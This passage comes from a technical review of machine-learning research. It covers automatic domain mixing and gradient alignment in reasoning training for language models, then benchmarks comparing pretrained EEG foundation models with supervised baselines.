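If some domains help the others more, a developer can train on them more often. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, adjust the proportions automatically during training, using the same six kinds of domain as Cheng and colleagues. Each domain receives a score:

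score = 0.2 × learnability + 0.8 × transferability

Learnability is high when the model gets some answers right and others wrong, because GRPO then produces large updates. Transferability is the average cosine similarity between a domain's recent gradients and those of the other domains, rescaled so that the best domain is near 1 and the worst near 0. Training draws more questions from domains with higher scores. The calculation uses gradients that training produces anyway and adds less than 1% to the running time.

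The table gives average accuracy over the six domains, with 1,000 training questions in each.

| Method | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Uniform mixing | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Learnability only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Learnability and transferability | 33.9 | 31.3 |

The full method gained 2.1 points over uniform mixing on both Qwen3 and Llama. Uniform mixing had already gained 14 points on Qwen3 and 7 on Llama, so including all the domains mattered much more than their exact proportions. About 40% of the 2.1-point gain on Qwen3 came from one logic-grid test, where the results of uniform mixing varied widely between repeats. With uneven amounts of data, the gain on Qwen3 was 1.9 points.

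Using learnability alone did slightly worse than uniform mixing on Llama. It tends to concentrate training on whichever domain is producing the largest updates, and science questions grew to about half of training. The full method shifted towards questions about tables, whose gradients agreed most with those of the other domains. In a separate test, training only on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training only on mathematics.

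Mathematics and code had the least aligned gradients, which often pointed against those of other domains. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned so much of both in pretraining that further updates were too specialised to help in other domains. This fits the explanation based on pretraining exposure, under which training on other domains easily improves mathematics, but training on mathematics helps them less. The method trained less on mathematics and code than uniform mixing did, yet average scores in those two domains didn't fall.

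Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmony in Diversity* that an average alignment near zero can mean either that domains barely affect each other or that strong help and strong harm cancel out. The same caution applies to the walking robots, whose average similarities were all small and positive even though two of the robots collapsed.

Their method changes the loss and leaves the proportions of the domains as they were. It splits each answer into segments at points where the model's predictions were uncertain, then compares the gradients of individual segments. A planning step in a mathematics answer might support a planning step in a program, while the algebra that follows competes with the program's syntax. An extra term in the loss strengthens the connection between segments that support each other and separates those that compete.

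Across mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, this method averaged 3.17 points more than methods that only reduce conflict, and 1.05 points more than training on each domain separately. The methods that only reduce conflict therefore averaged about two points less than separate training, possibly because they also suppressed updates that would have helped other domains.

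## Benchmark surveys of pretrained models for brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers use it to detect seizures, track sleep and let people control a computer by imagining movements. Labelled recordings are scarce because experts take a long time to annotate them, but unlabelled ones are plentiful, so many groups pretrain networks on pooled recordings. They usually hide parts of the signal and train the network to fill them in. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 55 such models, two thirds of them from 2025 or 2026.

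*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) tested more pretrained EEG models than any earlier benchmark. Its benchmark, EEG-Arena, covers 30 pretrained models, 25 supervised baselines trained only on labelled target data, and 57 tasks from 23 datasets, and required more than 20,000 evaluations.

### Differences between people, headsets and tasks

The skull and scalp weaken and blur the signal differently in each person. Electrode placement, contact with the skin, electrical noise in the room and the wearer's physical state also change the readings. Headsets differ too. The recordings in EEG-Arena have between 2 and 144 channels, and some datasets are bipolar, meaning each channel stores the voltage difference between two electrodes. Some networks accept only a fixed set of channels, while others take each electrode's position as an input and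 so can work with an unfamiliar headset.

A third difference is the timescale of the tasks. Sleep staging typically uses 30-second windows, while the brain's response to a rare event takes less than a second. A network trained on pooled data has to learn features that suit both.

A common correction for differences between people, called Euclidean alignment, needs no labels. It computes the average covariance matrix R of a person's recordings, which describes how strong the signal is at each electrode and how closely the electrodes vary together. It then transforms each recording X:

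aligned recording = R^(−1/2) × X

With a single electrode, this divides the signal by its typical size. With several, it gives everyone's recordings the same average covariance. It can't help if two people's brains respond differently to the same task, which is a concept shift.

### New people and new recordings of the same people

A within-subject test uses new recordings of people who are already in the training data, while a cross-subject test uses people who are not. The results can be very different. In one EEG-Arena task, networks classified whether a listener was attending to the left or the right, so guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 50%. ShallowConvNet, a small network without pretraining, scored 67.7% within subjects and 49.1% across subjects.

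Within-subject scores can also be too high if researchers cut a continuous recording into short windows and randomly split the windows between training and test sets. Neighbouring windows share slow drifts in the signal, so a network can recognise the recording instead of the brain activity. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk in their emotion test by fine-tuning on one film clip per emotion and testing on the others.

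The two kinds of test suit different uses. A cross-subject test shows whether a device could work for a new user without calibration, but it usually requires existing labelled recordings from many other people with the same headset and task. The within-subject tests in EEG-FM-Compass need only a short calibration session and use about a twentieth to a hundredth as much fine-tuning data.

### The same network with and without pretraining

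When a pretrained model beats a baseline, the reason may be its design and not its pretraining. An architecture-matched comparison removes this ambiguity by training the same network twice on the same labelled data, once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones:

gain from pretraining = score from pretrained weights − score from random weights

Chen and colleagues did this for ten designs. After one pass through the labelled data, pretraining had improved the average result across tasks for eight of them. By the end of training, it had done so for all ten, by an average of 8.2 percentage points.

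A large gain can also mean that the network trained badly from random weights. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) made the same comparison on five datasets and found a small gain for one model, CBraMod, and none for another, BIOT. A third model, BrainOmni, scored exactly at chance on four of the five datasets when trained from random weights, so almost any pretraining would look helpful by comparison. EEGNet, a small 2018 network without pretraining, averaged 0.735, higher than any of the newer models trained from random weights.

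A model that gains from pretraining may still not be the best choice. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the models in EEG-Arena on a three-class task (left hand, right hand and foot). "Frozen" means that only a new final layer was trained.

| Model | Random weights | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 65.3 | 60.1 | 72.1 |
| CSBrain | 51.4 | 54.8 | 74.1 |
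| CodeBrain | 71.4 | 61.2 | 75.8 |
| EEGMamba | 66.4 | 64.1 | 68.5 |
| EEGConformer | 79.4 | | |

Pretraining improved all four designs that used it, by 2 to 23 points, but EEGConformer beat them without pretraining. Comparing each design with and without pretraining shows whether pooled data helps, but a developer choosing a model needs the comparison with EEGConformer.

### Why the gain grew with more labels

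Chen and colleagues repeated the matched comparison with 2% to 100% of the labelled training data. The average gain from pretraining rose from 0.4 points with 2% of the labels to 8.2 points with all of them. All ten designs benefited from pretraining when they had at least 25% of the labels. Theory and the hospital studies suggest the opposite pattern, in which outside data should help most when local data is scarce.

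Chen and colleagues suggest that pretraining learns general features, and that a network needs enough labels to adapt them to a task. This is plausible because EEG is noisy. Liu and colleagues point out that a network trained to reconstruct the raw signal may use much of its capacity on noise that is useless for later tasks. Fine-tuning then has to find the useful features, which is hard with very few examples, such as the 50 trials that make up 2% of a 2,500-trial dataset.

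The two findings may also fit a single curve, in which the gain from pretraining rises and then falls as the number of labels grows. With almost no labels, the pretrained network and the one started from random weights are both close to guessing, so the gain is small. With unlimited labels, the network started from random weights should catch up. Most EEG datasets are small, so even the full training set may not be large enough for that to happen.

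The models also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. On one three-class task, the pretrained REVE-base scored 58.0% with 2% of the labels, compared with 33.2% when trained from random weights, which is no better than guessing. With all the labels, the scores were 61.7% and 54.8%. Its gain from pretraining fell from 25 points to 7, as expected from theory. On the same task, pretraining slightly lowered CBraMod's score both with 2% of the labels and with all of them. A laboratory with few labels can't assume from the average that pretraining will be useless, or from REVE-base's results that it will help.

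### Larger models and more recordings

Larger models did not consistently do better in EEG-Arena. REVE-base (69 million weights) beat REVE-large (408 million) on average, and the smallest of three ST-EEGFormer models beat the other two on non-bipolar recordings. Chen and colleagues warn that the models also differ in design, pretraining data and training method, so these results don't show that size has no effect. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) kept the core design and pretraining objective fixed and found that larger networks improved results after full fine-tuning, though less consistently with frozen features.

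The evidence for more pretraining data is stronger because Chen and colleagues changed only the amount of data. They pretrained REVE-base six times, on 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings, and fine-tuned each version. From the smallest amount to the largest, average performance rose by 6.69 points within subjects and 4.22 points on new people, or about 1.2 and 0.7 points per doubling of the data.

With more pretraining data, fine-tuning moved the weights less but changed the network's outputs more. Springer and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in language models, where small changes to the weights harmed performance more after long pretraining. In REVE-base, however, the greater sensitivity came with better results.

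Pretraining datasets with more hours of recordings usually also include more people, headsets and tasks, and this variety may matter more than duration. In *LaBraM at Scale*, some networks beat others of the same size despite pretraining on fewer hours, possibly because their recordings came from a wider range of sources. The paper also found that performance on downstream tasks could fall while the pretraining loss was still improving. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) varied the share of its pretraining data from 10% to 100%. The first increases helped most, and added data helped especially when the target recordings differed more from the pretraining data.

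### Why the benchmarks disagree

EEG-FM-Compass first appeared in January 2026. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed in June with far more datasets but only two baselines.

| | EEG-FM-Compass | OmniEEG-Bench | EEG-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Supervised baselines | 8 | 2 | 25 |
| Datasets | 13 | 54 | 23 |
| Pretrained models against baselines | Baselines competitive on many tasks | Depends on whether features are frozen | Pretrained models ahead on most tasks |
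| Larger models | Not reliably better | Better with frozen features | Not reliably better |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the pretrained features are frozen or fine-tuned. With frozen features, only five of the ten pretrained models in OmniEEG-Bench ranked better on average than EEGConformer. After full fine-tuning, seven did, and nine beat EEGNet. BrainOmni ranked first with frozen features, but CBraMod, LaBraM and FEMBA took the top three places after full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues likewise found that most models did worse with frozen features, often by a large margin. A test with frozen features measures what pretraining has made easy to read out, while full fine-tuning also measures how well the network can learn from the new labels.

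The choice of baselines also matters. According to Chen and colleagues, three of eleven earlier benchmarks included no supervised neural networks as baselines. EEG-FM-Compass uses general-purpose networks, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge are not always the best available for a given task. EEG-Arena adds networks designed for sleep, seizures, emotions and imagined movement, which makes its pretrained models' lead more convincing.

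Data leakage can favour pretrained models when their pretraining data includes recordings from the test dataset. The model has then already adapted to the headset, and perhaps to the people, even if it never saw the labels. EEG-Arena leaves such results out of its rankings. Liu and colleagues calculated their rankings with and without these results, and the leading models kept their order, so leakage probably doesn't explain their main findings. Leaving results out makes average ranks harder to compare, though, because different models are then ranked on different sets of tasks.

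### A general stage and a task-family stage

In *STEAM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second round of pretraining on related tasks helps, much as Reed and colleagues did for images. Their network, also called STEAM, has about 10 million weights. It first trains on about 1,800 hours of unlabelled clinical recordings from Temple University Hospital. In the second stage, it trains on either seven datasets of imagined movement or two of emotion, and also learns from their labels. Finally, it fine-tunes on a small amount of labelled data from each person in a target dataset that neither stage included.

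The table gives balanced accuracy with each stage alone, both or neither.

| Pretraining | Imagined movement | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 57.8 |
| General stage only | 81.8 | 61.2 |
| Task-family stage only | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Both stages | 82.9 | 65.2 |

Using both stages worked best, but it beat the task-family stage alone by only 0.9 points on imagined movement, compared with 2.2 on emotion. These targets include only 12 and 15 people, so the smaller difference could easily change with another group.

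The second stage helped largely because it included labelled examples of related tasks. Without the labels, the two stages together scored 80.8 on imagined movement, worse than the general stage alone, and 62.6 on emotion, so further self-supervised training on similar recordings was not enough. The headset may also have contributed to the emotion result. SEED-V, one of the two emotion datasets in the second stage, comes from the same research group as the target dataset, SEED, and both use 62 electrodes, although no one took part in both.

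Starting from the weights learned in the general stage also made the emotion stage faster. On SEED, the network reached a chosen accuracy in 2.8 times fewer epochs (passes through the emotion-stage data) than from random weights. Like the speed-up that Reed and colleagues reported, this figure excludes the training done in the general stage, which processed about 16 times as many seconds of recording as the entire emotion stage.

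Freezing most of STEAM hurt performance much less than freezing the models in the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues updated only the final layer and the layers that first process the signal, about 5% of the weights. This beat full fine-tuning on three of six classification datasets and scored at most 1.3 points lower on the others, though it did clearly worse at estimating alertness on a continuous scale. Adapting the layers closest to the input makes sense when much of the shift comes from the headset and the person.

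Part of STEAM's lead over these rivals does not come from pretraining. Without pretraining, it scored 79.3 on imagined movement, while the best general pretrained rival scored 70.3 and the best supervised baseline 77.1. On emotion, pretraining accounts for most of the lead. Without pretraining, STEAM was 1.9 points ahead of the best rival, and with both stages it was 9.3 points ahead. Comparing only the finished models could not have separated the effect of pretraining from the advantage STEAM already had from its design or training procedure.

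### Comparisons that a single paper leaves out

A survey can include strong models that the developers of a new model did not test. STEAM had an average rank of 1.43 in its own paper, and CBraMod was second at 6.50. But that comparison did not include REVE-base, which leads EEG-Arena on non-bipolar recordings. A survey also uses the same training and test split for every model, and its developers can't choose only the tasks that suit one model.

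The surveys are not entirely independent, however. The EEG-Arena team includes developers of HEAR, one of the models near the top of its rankings, and the EEG-FM-Compass team also built STEAM. The three benchmarks also share several datasets, including SEED and the sleep dataset Sleep-EDF.

Surveys of finished models also can't separate causes that change together. In OmniEEG-Bench, models did better with frozen features if they were larger or had been pretrained on more datasets, but performance was most strongly linked to publication year. Newer models also tend to have better designs and training methods, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from those improvements. Lu and colleagues found that performance was only weakly linked to hours of recording and number of people, whereas EEG-Arena's controlled experiment found a steady benefit from more hours. The controlled result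 is better evidence of cause, but it covers a single design, and nobody has yet shown that another would gain as much from the same recordings.
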